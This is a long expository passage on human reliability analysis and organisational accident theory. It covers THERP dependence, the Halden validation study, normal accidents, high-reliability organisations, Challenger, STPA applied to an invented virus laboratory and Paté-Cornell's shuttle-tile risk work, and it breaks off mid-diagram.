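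Dependence also changes which improvements are worth making. Adding a fourth inspector cuts the risk a hundredfold if the inspectors are independent, but only halves it under high dependence. Training that reduced everyone's k to 0.001 would cut the risk a thousandfold in the first case and about tenfold in the second. An organisation with highly dependent checks would often do better to make one of them different, for instance by giving the last inspector a different instrument and not telling him what the others found.

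Dependence between failures matters most when safety rests on many layers. *Human Reliability Analysis* (French, Bedford and colleagues, 2011), a critical review for managers, gives the example of seven safety barriers that each fail one time in ten. If the barriers are independent, the whole system fails one time in ten million. Applying THERP's rule for high dependence gives 0.1 × 0.55⁶, or about one in 360. Even low dependence makes failure about nine times as likely as it would be under independence. Anyone who argues that many defences make a catastrophe very improbable is therefore relying on independence for most of that improbability.

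People readily create dependencies between safety barriers that engineers meant to be separate. French and colleagues describe a leak at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, where staff had signs of a problem for months. They believed that such a modern plant couldn't leak, and they put off investigating partly because they expected other layers of protection to cover them, so having several barriers made each one weaker. At Chernobyl, pressure to finish an experiment within a fixed time led operators to compromise several barriers at once.

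The weights in the THERP equations, however, are assumptions. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a basis for them, and that the original handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to update them using data from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. They estimated weights between 20 and 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions, whereas THERP uses 5 per cent for "low" dependence and 50 per cent for "high".

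These estimates are probably too high. Each is based on 12 to 16 runs with one or two double failures, and the list includes only pairs that had a double failure. Yang and Park also set k at 0.001, reasoning that the students' observed error rates already included some dependence. But the students failed one of these actions in a third of their runs, and using that rate as its k would reduce the weight for the first pair from 53 to 30 per cent. The experiment shows how to measure dependence, and a larger one could produce usable estimates.

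With a rule for dependence, the analyst can finish the autoclave example. Suppose that either reader alone would miss a wrong cycle on the printout with probability 0.1. The technician believes she chose the right one, so her check is highly dependent on her first error and fails with probability (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Her colleague comes to it fresh but trusts her, which is low dependence, and gives 0.145. These figures go into a fault tree alongside the failures of the machine:

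```
Live virus leaves in the rubbish (0.0005)
└── AND
    ├── The load contains live virus (0.1)
    └── The load leaves unsterilised (0.005)
        └── OR
            ├── The autoclave breaks down and nobody notices (0.0002)
            └── AND (0.0048)
                ├── The technician selects the short cycle (0.06)
                ├── She misses it on the printout (0.55)
                └── Her colleague misses it too (0.145)
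```

The result is one unsterilised load in 2,000, compared with one in 12,500 if the readers were independent. The exact figure is less useful than the comparison between branches. Wrong cycles account for about 96 per cent of the unsterilised loads, so a more reliable autoclave would barely reduce the risk, while one that scanned a label on the bag and blocked the short cycle would remove nearly all of it. If the 0.06 were five times too high, wrong cycles would still account for more than 80 per cent, and the laboratory should still buy the autoclave that scans labels.

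### From the task to the situation

French and colleagues criticise early HRA for treating the operator as one more component, like a pump that sometimes fails to start. Later methods put more weight on the situation. One of these is CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998. The analyst rates nine general conditions, such as working hours and the time available. The ratings indicate how much control a person is likely to have, from "strategic", with time to plan ahead, down to "scrambled", which is close to panic. Each of these modes has its own range of error probabilities.

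ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, came from the NRC's efforts to deal with errors of commission. *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis* (Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues, 1995) had laid out an approach to these errors and to dependence. An ATHEANA team looks for combinations of plant conditions and human expectations that would make the wrong action seem right. In the laboratory, the team might ask what happens when a new autoclave arrives with the two buttons in reverse order. Somebody who has used the old one for ten years will then press the wrong button quickly and confidently. HEART would lower the estimated chance of error because the task is "highly practised", even though the practice makes this error more likely. The ATHEANA team describes the situation and then relies on expert judgement for its probability.

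The NRC also needed a simpler method for routine use, which led to SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk method for human reliability. NRC guidance divides it into five steps. The analyst decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance shaping factors, calculates the adjusted probability, allows for dependence and checks the answer against a minimum value. The starting probability for an action is 0.001, a twentieth of HEART's figure for a routine task. The two methods divide up work differently, so these figures don't strictly contradict each other, but an analyst who switched methods could get a very different result for the autoclave before considering any conditions.

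### Predictions against real crews

An early validation by Barry Kirwan and colleagues was encouraging. They asked assessors to use THERP, HEART and a third method, JHEDI, to estimate error rates for tasks whose true rates Kirwan's team knew. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, a later study that used HEART, reports that the estimates correlated significantly with the true values and that an average of 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, with a range of 60 to 87 per cent. That is precise enough to separate a task that people get wrong one time in ten from one they get wrong one time in ten thousand, but more than a quarter of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

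The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, was a harder test. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each handled four emergencies in a full-scope reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions for fifteen possible failures, using methods that included all five described above. The crews did not know which emergencies they would face, the staff who scored the crews had not seen the predictions, and the assessors evaluated the predictions before they saw the scores.

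Each emergency had an easy and a difficult version. In one emergency, a tube bursts inside a steam generator, and the crew must find the damaged generator and isolate it. All fourteen crews managed this in the easy version. In the difficult version, some of the radiation indicators were not working, and seven crews failed. The task was defined the same way in both versions, so an analyst who gave "isolate the generator" a single probability would have been badly wrong about at least one version.

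The methods gave widely varying probabilities for the same failures, even though every team had the same detailed descriptions. Some underestimated the chance of failure on the most difficult tasks, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Their analysts had either left out diagnosis or described the difficulties without raising the probability. In several sets of predictions, the probabilities for very easy and very difficult tasks differed by less than a factor of ten. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator can't treat any method's estimates as a safe upper limit.

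ATHEANA and a similar French method, MERMOS, did better at describing how a crew would fail. In some runs, for example, crews monitored abnormal water levels but did not stop to analyse them because they were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply. Such accounts often matched what crews did, but the teams that wrote the best ones did not necessarily produce better probability estimates.

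The study could properly test only large failure probabilities. Fourteen successes in fourteen attempts are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 19 per cent. Confirming a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, which no simulator programme is likely to attempt for one task. Researchers have therefore done the least testing on the low failure probabilities that make a system look safe.

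The results also suggest that analysts can assume too much dependence. In a second type of emergency, some crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry, but all of those crews started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most analysts, using THERP's rule, had overestimated the chance that a crew would fail this second time. The crews probably recovered because they had new information by then, since a dry steam generator is hard to overlook. Three inspectors who look at the same part get no new information, so high dependence is much more plausible for them.

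The NRC took up this point in its newest method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). In the version it issued in 2021, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for later actions, instead of mainly counting what the actions have in common, such as the same crew or procedure. The NRC has also collected human error data from plant operations, simulators and published research to support the probabilities in IDHEAS-ECA, the version for practical use. These are sensible responses to the faults found at Halden, but it would take another blind trial to show that they produce better predictions. The Halden study did not test whether two teams using the same method would agree, and the NRC designed a smaller American study partly to find out.

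Another proposal is to use AI and computer models of human thinking. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, describe systems that could watch operators for signs of overload, fatigue or stress and update the estimated chance of error during a shift. They conclude that combining these tools with HRA markedly improves prediction, but list scarce data, opaque algorithms and dependence on expert judgement as persistent problems. Continuous monitoring would produce far more data about ordinary shifts than about rare emergencies, where the Halden analysts made their worst predictions.

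### Outside the control room

HRA works best when many people have done the same task many times and everybody agrees on what counts as doing it correctly. Some tasks relevant to existential risk fit this description. Laboratory staff change gloves and sterilise waste every day, and technicians maintain warheads from written procedures. For such tasks, the main obstacle to using HRA is a lack of local data, which an organisation could collect.

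French and colleagues sort decisions by how well people understand cause and effect in the situation, from "known" and "knowable" to "complex" and "chaotic". They argue that most human reliability analysis methods cover repetitive tasks in the first two groups, while many of the worst dangers arise in the other two. In their account of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators faced a hydrogen bubble that the reactor's designers had not anticipated, and they behaved sensibly given what they believed was happening. An analyst counting departures from correct performance would have found none in that part of the accident.

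The same problem arises when the head of a laboratory decides whether to make a virus more transmissible. It would be a mistake to use HEART's base probability for totally unfamiliar tasks done at speed (0.55, with bounds of 0.35 and 0.97), because experts disagree about whether such an experiment is an error at all, and there are few past cases to count. The analyst would need different evidence, such as how often review boards have later regretted approving work.

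Errors of commission are too varied to list even for a well-understood plant, so ATHEANA narrows the search by using experts who know how the plant behaves and can work out when someone would misunderstand it. With a new technology, the experts may share that misunderstanding. A review team of the physicists who designed Castle Bravo would probably have accepted the mistaken assumption about lithium.

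The methods work even less well for deliberate acts. HEART includes a multiplier of 2 for an incentive to use more dangerous procedures, which suits a technician who skips the second signature because she wants to go home, but not a saboteur. He can choose a day when the colleague is away or forge the signature, so a check that catches 99 per cent of honest mistakes may catch none of his actions. His probability of success depends on what he knows about the defences, so the analyst can't treat it as a fixed error rate.

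French and colleagues distinguish between using HRA to judge a system from outside, by estimating its total risk for a regulator, and using it to improve the system from within. They think the methods are too weak for the first purpose but have considerable potential for the second. The evidence from Halden supports both views, since the analysts were better at describing failures than at estimating their probabilities. In the autoclave example, the laboratory should act on the finding that wrong cycles dominate, but any estimate of pandemic risk that uses the one in 2,000 figure should put a wide range around it.

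Even for that internal purpose, an analyst usually looks only at the task and its immediate conditions. HEART has a multiplier of 3 for the absence of an independent check, so the analyst can show what the laboratory would gain from a second reader. If that post has been vacant for a year because the director spent the money on another experiment, the analyst enters the same multiplier, and the calculation doesn't include the director's decision.

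## Why do well-run organisations still have accidents, and what can safety engineering do about it?

A competent director can leave a safety post vacant to pay for another experiment without breaking any rules. Sociologists and engineers have several theories of how such ordinary decisions lead to accidents, and they disagree about whether good management can prevent the worst accidents.

### Accidents that come with the design

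The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most pessimistic theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, and nobody had foreseen the combination.

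Perrow blamed two features of such plants. The first is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines as the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The second feature is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little time to work out what is happening. Perrow thought that a system with both would sooner or later have a "normal accident", in which small failures combine and spread before anyone can stop them. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is one more part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had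 fitted inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled systems should have more of these accidents than simpler systems with similar hazards, however well people run them. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that the record contradicts him. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated much lower, has a long history of deadly accidents.

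The weapons record is weaker evidence than it looks. At 95 per cent confidence, sixty years without an accidental detonation rule out only a constant yearly chance of one above about 5 per cent. Perrow also said that "normal" describes a property of the system and that such accidents may be rare. That is a fair reply, but it makes his theory hard to test, because almost any clean record is compatible with it.

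A bigger problem is that Perrow gave examples of complexity and coupling but no scale for measuring either. He admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. Leveson and colleagues would instead rate individual designs by their engineering features. They also point out that engineers can choose more loosely coupled designs. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. Complexity and tight coupling are therefore worth reducing, even if accidents aren't inevitable.

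### Organisations with good records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers took a more hopeful approach by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and colleagues later described five habits that these organisations share.

| Habit | What it might mean in a laboratory |
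|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff report a torn glove even though nobody fell ill |
| Reluctance to simplify | Nobody closes an investigation with the words "human error" |
| Sensitivity to operations | Managers know that the night shift is one person short |
| Commitment to resilience | Staff practise getting out safely when the power fails |
| Deference to expertise | The technician who understands the ventilation can overrule the professor |

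The theory predicts that an organisation with these habits will have fewer accidents than a similar one without them. If the two did equally well, that would be evidence against the theory, but the best-known studies don't make that comparison, because the researchers chose organisations that had already succeeded. If a hundred careless organisations each had a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year, about 74 of them would go thirty years without one. A researcher who studied only those 74 would still find habits that seemed to explain their safety.

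Some defenders now define these organisations as ones that seek reliability, whether or not they have achieved it. This improves the definition, but it doesn't show that the organisations' habits make them more reliable.

Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations in these studies had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, and La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini described the staff as having "nearly full knowledge" of its technical side. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing, and doing so was almost always safe because the surrounding sky was nearly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has led to near misses. People on the spot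 can safely make such decisions if they know what is happening elsewhere or have an option that is safe regardless.

The strongest case for the hopeful view may be SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping water out of its submarines. When Leveson and colleagues wrote, the Navy had gone 45 years without losing a submarine in the programme to hull failure. They accept that SUBSAFE puts safety first, but note that it covers only flooding and that the Navy has no competitors to drive it out of business. The technology in a laboratory that engineers new viruses is still changing and far from fully understood, so its director could not expect the Navy's results even after adopting all five habits. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both schools against near misses with American nuclear weapons, but Leveson and colleagues think his cases could support either.

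### How a safe system becomes less safe

James Reason, whose work on latent failures appeared earlier, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Training, alarms and inspections are separate slices, and each has holes that open, close and move as staff and equipment change. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. If the model is right, investigators should find failures in several defences, some of them years old. They usually do, but no defence is perfect, so they would probably find failures in a safe organisation too. Testing the model would require counting the holes in organisations that had no accident. The model also doesn't explain why holes line up. Often they do because one decision, such as a budget cut, opened several of them.

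Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how the holes grow. Managers push for efficiency and workers prefer to save effort, so everyone finds small shortcuts, most of which work. Practice drifts towards a boundary beyond which accidents happen, and nobody can see the boundary until they cross it. His example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the crew's work. Each decision could look sensible to the group that made it, but no group knew how its decisions would interact with the others.

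Researchers can measure part of this drift by recording how often staff skip a step. If the rate stayed level for years under heavy cost pressure that nobody resisted, Rasmussen's theory would look doubtful. The further claim that, once a system has drifted far enough, some other event would have caused the accident if the actual trigger hadn't is harder to test, because investigators can't repeat the events without that trigger.

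The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People who repeatedly see a warning sign without a disaster come to treat it as normal. The standard itself therefore changes, whereas Rasmussen described practice moving away from the standard.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would never damage the rings, but they found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that the damaged ring had a margin of safety, noted that there was a second ring behind it, and accepted the risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they extended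 the range they considered acceptable.

On the evening before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting until the temperature reached 12 °C, the temperature at the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers then overruled the engineers. The engineers' charts did not compare flights that had damage with flights that had none. The presidential commission on the accident later made that comparison and found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 17 °C or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights.

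Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had followed NASA's rules, and that years of documented, reasonable-looking decisions had made a damaged O-ring seem ordinary. Many people had concluded instead that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Evidence that the managers had broken the rules and understood the danger would count against Vaughan's explanation. According to Leveson and colleagues, the second O-ring made things worse because it gave the decision-makers confidence that the shuttle would survive if the first one failed, but when the first failed, it led the second to fail too.

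If no accident follows a warning sign, that is weak evidence that the underlying fault is harmless. Suppose an engineer thinks a damaged ring destroys the shuttle either one time in ten or one time in a hundred, and considers the two rates equally likely. Seven safe flights with damaged rings should raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50 to 66 per cent, because there would be a 48 per cent chance of seven safe flights even if the higher rate were true.

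A critic can reply that the warning stands out only in hindsight. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had some 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and that at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems among them. Most of those problems never killed anyone. NASA couldn't have used Vaughan's theory to predict which waiver would be fatal, but the theory does suggest looking for a limit that keeps moving after each survived incident, although nobody understands the cause any better.

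### Safety as a problem of control

If people will always adapt, an organisation could try to get better at adapting. Resilience engineering aims to do this by strengthening a system's ability to adjust before, during and after a disturbance. Erik Hollnagel's related idea of "Safety-II" is to study how everyday work usually goes well, whereas "Safety-I" studies accidents. Read and colleagues note that supporters see the two as complementary.

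In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) objects that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson and colleagues also argue that the information needed to tell whether a departure from procedure is good or bad usually arrives too late.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which starts by distinguishing reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999, had reliable parts and still crashed. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. Nobody had told the people writing the software to allow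 for this, so the program treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

STAMP treats this as a failure of control. The spacecraft's engines must not stop before landing, and nothing in the design enforced that constraint. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include laws, budgets, procedures and shared values as well as machinery. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the thing it controls and relies on feedback to keep that model accurate. Many accidents happen when the model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island thought the valve was shut, and the light gave them no reason to change that model.

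Controls also weaken over time, so Leveson's group sometimes simulates how they change. In a model of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, trying to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone. It also made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget in the model. These results depend on the modellers' assumptions about how managers and engineers behave.

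It is hard to think of an accident that could contradict STAMP, since almost any accident involves a constraint that nobody enforced. A better test is whether analysts who use STAMP find dangers that others miss. They look for these dangers using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out its four steps.

### Should work resume after the alarm?

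An imaginary laboratory works with a dangerous influenza virus. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so air flows inward and carries no virus out. One afternoon an exhaust fan stops and an alarm sounds. The scientists seal their samples and leave, and a technician goes to repair the fan. The supervisor must decide when the scientists can go back in.

The first step is to define the losses and hazards. A *loss* is something unacceptable, in this case the infection of people outside the laboratory. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here the hazard is that a sample is open while air flows outward. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that nobody may open a sample unless air is flowing inward.

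The second step is to map the control structure, meaning who controls what and what information comes back to them.

| Controller | Can do | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Set the budget, the deadlines and the rule for restarting | A monthly list of completed experiments |
| Supervisor | Let the scientists in or keep them out | A light on the panel and a call from the technician |
| Technician | Repair the fans and silence the alarm | The speed of the fan |
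| Scientists | Open or seal the samples | What they can see in the room |

The map already reveals two weaknesses. Nobody directly checks which way the air is flowing, and the director never hears about alarms.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which the table applies to the supervisor's permission to resume work.

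| How the action could be unsafe | Permission to resume work |
|---|---|
| Someone withholds it | Does not cause this hazard, because the samples stay sealed |
| Someone gives it | She lets the scientists in while air is flowing outward |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | She lets them in while the technician is still testing the fans, which could reverse the airflow |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Her permission still stands when the airflow reverses again |

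The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the technician silences the alarm while he works, as the manual allows. The panel light turns green whenever no alarm is sounding, even if the problem remains. He restarts the exhaust fan and calls the supervisor to say that it is running, but it is running too slowly to remove all the air that the other fans push in. He assumes that she will check the air pressure, and she assumes that he has. The director's rule allows work to resume when the light is green and the technician has called, so the supervisor lets the scientists in.

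The same mistake may also happen because the laboratory has had nineteen false alarms that year, or because the cells may die if nobody feeds them by evening. The analyst also looks for correct decisions that people fail to carry out, such as an order to stay out that reaches the day shift but not the night shift.

A conventional fault tree for the same hazard might look like this:

```
A sample is open while air flows outward
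└── AND
    ├── The exhaust fan fails
    └── The scientists work anyway
        └── OR
            ├── The alarm does not sound
            └── The supervisor ignores the alarm
```

In the scenario with the green light, the alarm sounded and the supervisor took it seriously. Neither of the two lowest events happened, so according to this tree the scientists were safe. If the alarm never failed and the supervisor always obeyed it, the calculated risk would fall to zero, but the actual problem would remain.

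An analyst who thought of the misleading light should add it to the tree as a third branch, because human reliability analysis might then give it a probability. STPA has the advantage of directing the analyst to ask what the supervisor believes and how she would find out if she were wrong. The remedies are then fairly obvious. The light should show the measured direction of the airflow, and a lock could keep the door shut until air is flowing inward. The director should also receive a count of all alarms, including false ones, because nineteen false alarms are a reason to pay for a better sensor.

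### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, using much less time and money. They developed the method and wrote its handbook, so other people's findings are worth considering too.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system, using a different method for each system. The methods were STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences.

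| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but was the slowest, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. Per minute, it still found about 10 per cent more requirements than FMEA and 45 per cent more than fault trees. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the sample is only three lists for each method. Each method's percentage is a share of everything the students reported, so a danger that all of them missed doesn't count against any method. Few of the students had done safety analysis before.

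Other comparisons are less favourable. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that brakes a car before a collision and got similar results. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried STPA on the backup cooling for a pool of used fuel at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. The plant's existing analysis contained 40 ways for components to fail and four operator errors, and STPA identified all of them.

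Koivisto found that STPA described the human errors in more detail. The existing model gave a single probability that an operator would either not recognise that the system was needed or fail to operate it, while STPA distinguished causes such as wrong instructions, a mistaken picture of the situation and flooding that blocked the way to a valve. On the four-level scale, this moves the errors from "given one probability" towards "explained". Koivisto still concluded that the benefit was small for the extra time it took. The system was fairly simple and had no automatic control, so there may have been less to discover with STPA.

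These studies suggest that STPA is worth adding where people and software interact in complicated ways, but they don't show that it prevents accidents. Its use has spread anyway. Airlines and regulators can consult *Guidance on STPA* (2024) from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to advanced AI.

STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas consider this a strength, because they don't think people and software fail at random the way worn parts do, and they want designers to prevent unsafe actions however unlikely they seem. This makes sense for a laboratory that is still being designed, but Koivisto points out that the owner of an existing plant can't fix every scenario on a long list and needs to know which to fix first.

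Analysts could use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate probabilities for the few that seem most dangerous, with wide ranges where the evidence is poor. This would be better than borrowing the "risk priority number" from FMEA, which can mislead badly when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. The version that Sulaman and colleagues describe multiplies scores from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. An event with the maximum score for severity and the minimum for the other two gets 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while a minor nuisance that scores 2 on everything gets 8.

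### Before the first accident

An organisation can blame an individual only after an accident, and only if somebody was present at it. If a catastrophe has never happened, an organisation that looks only for careless people may conclude that it has no problem. An analyst who studies the system can find problems before an accident. The misleading green light is there during normal operation, so anyone who asks what it measures can discover the problem before a fan stops.

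Blame also discourages people from reporting evidence of problems. If the technician with the torn glove had expected the laboratory to examine its staffing and gloves instead of suspending her, she would have been more likely to report her cough, and the director would have learned about a near miss. Individuals still matter, because a better panel light won't stop someone who wants to release the virus.

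The systems approach also has a serious weakness here, because it draws mostly on past accidents in industries with decades of experience. If a catastrophe has never happened, analysts cannot check that the control structure includes the controller who will matter most, or that their list of scenarios includes the fatal one.

A laboratory can go a long time without a disaster even when its margin of safety has nearly gone. Its director therefore has to look at the margin itself, by counting how often staff silenced an alarm, worked alone or resumed work without an airflow reading. If those counts rise every year, the laboratory should act, even though the director can't use them to calculate the probability of an escape.

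## Can organisational failings be put into a probability?

A director who counts silenced alarms can see that her laboratory's margin of safety is shrinking. To choose between hiring another technician and buying a better airflow sensor, she would also need to know how much each would reduce the chance of an escape. Some engineers have tried to estimate these effects by extending probabilistic risk assessment to cover management.

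*The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) argued that ordinary risk assessment concentrates on the physical system and leaves out why people make errors in it. SAM stands for System, Actions and Management, and the analyst works through the levels in that order. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) gives the example of an oil tanker that loses propulsion.

The analyst first estimates the chance that the engine fails, that the ship drifts out of control, that it runs aground and that a tank breaks open. She then asks whose actions change those probabilities. Poor maintenance makes engine failure more likely, and a skilled crew is more likely to control the drift. Finally, she looks for the management decisions behind those actions, such as the time allowed for maintenance and the policy on hiring. Management decisions come first in the chain of causes, but starting with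 the ship helps the analyst ignore management problems that couldn't sink it.

The calculation can be written as

P(accident | management) = Σ P(accident | actions) × P(actions | management)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum covers every combination of actions, such as good maintenance with an unskilled crew. A new hiring policy changes the last term, and the formula converts that into a change in the chance of an accident.

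A cruder approach is to attribute a fixed share of the risk to human error. One study of shipping in Prince William Sound, Alaska, assumed that human error caused 80 per cent of the risk and technical failure the rest. *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an appendix to a National Research Council review of that study, objects that the share varies widely between systems and types of accident. The analyst may also count an engine failure caused by bad maintenance twice, because it fits both categories.

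### The shuttle's heat tiles

After the *Challenger* accident, NASA funded Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck to study the tiles that protected the space shuttle from the heat of re-entry. About 25,000 black tiles covered the orbiter's aluminium skin. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck divided the surface into zones. For each zone, they estimated four probabilities, each conditional on the previous step: that a tile comes off, that its neighbours follow, that hot gas burns through the gap, and that the damage underneath destroys the shuttle.

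*Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* found that 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. An average tile in the critical 15 per cent therefore carried about 32 times as much risk as an average tile elsewhere. NASA's procedures required a detailed inspection of 10 per cent of the tiles before each flight. Technicians who chose these at random from all the tiles would cover 10 per cent of the risk, but choosing at random from the critical 15 per cent would cover about 57 per cent with the same amount of work.

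In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell describes what she learned from the technicians at Kennedy Space Center. NASA paid them slightly less than machinists, so experienced people left for other jobs. Those who stayed were under pressure to get the shuttle ready for its next flight, and at least one had started spitting in the tile glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond later. Maintenance crews had found a few barely attached tiles, and such tiles could still pass the standard pull test.

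Pieces of insulating foam were also coming off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hitting the tiles, a problem no technician could have fixed. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, note that different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. Nobody connected the foam to the tile damage until a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile.

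Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, roughly a tenth of the total risk. They recommended testing the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforcing the insulation on the tank and boosters. They calculated that such improvements could reduce the tile risk by about 70 per cent, which would have lowered the shuttle's total risk by about 7 per cent.

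NASA raised the technicians' wages and used the map of critical tiles to plan inspections. It didn't develop a way to test the bonds without damaging them, improve the attachment of the foam or give astronauts a way to repair the heat shield in orbit. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the crew died on re-entry on 1 February. NASA had lost its copy of Paté-Cornell's report and asked her for another the next day.

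Paté-Cornell's 1990 report identified the foam as a danger and included its likely paths, but the study did not predict exactly this accident. The foam seems to have hit the reinforced carbon edge of the wing first, and she had generally not examined that material.

Before the accident, NASA thought her estimate was too high and asked a contractor to redo it. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded tiles. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to one in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and it went back to about one in 1,000. At 95 per cent confidence, one loss in 68 flights is compatible with a true average of 0.03 to 5.6 losses over that many flights, so the contractor had too little data to justify lowering the estimate. It was better to count weak bonds, because crews could find them before a tile fell off.

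Paté-Cornell used a similar method to compare changes in how hospitals manage anaesthetists. Anaesthesia causes death or brain damage in about one in 10,000 otherwise safe operations. The hospitals worried most about drug and alcohol abuse among anaesthetists, but in the model, distraction and incompetence contributed far more to the risk.

| Change in management | Predicted fall in the patient's risk |
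|---|---|
| Recertify anaesthetists | 23 to 29% |
| Train them regularly on simulators | 16% |
| Supervise trainees better | 14% |
| Limit time on duty | 6% |

These are predictions from statistics and expert opinion, and the simulator figure assumes anaesthetists learn what the training covers. If the costs were similar, a hospital could still reasonably start with recertification, because the estimate for duty hours would have to be almost four times too low to change the order. Both studies reach "explained" on the four-level scale because they connect the risk to things a manager can change.

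### An invented network for one laboratory

The diagrams behind these studies are closely related to Bayesian networks. Here is a small network, with invented numbers, for the laboratory with the faulty exhaust fan. After each repair, the technician should test the airflow, and the supervisor should ask for the result before she lets the scientists back in. A safety officer normally reminds them both, but the post is vacant during 20 per cent of repairs.

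```
             Safety post vacant (20% of repairs)
                  │                    │
                  ▼                    ▼
     Technician skips test    Supervisor doesn't ask
                  │                    │
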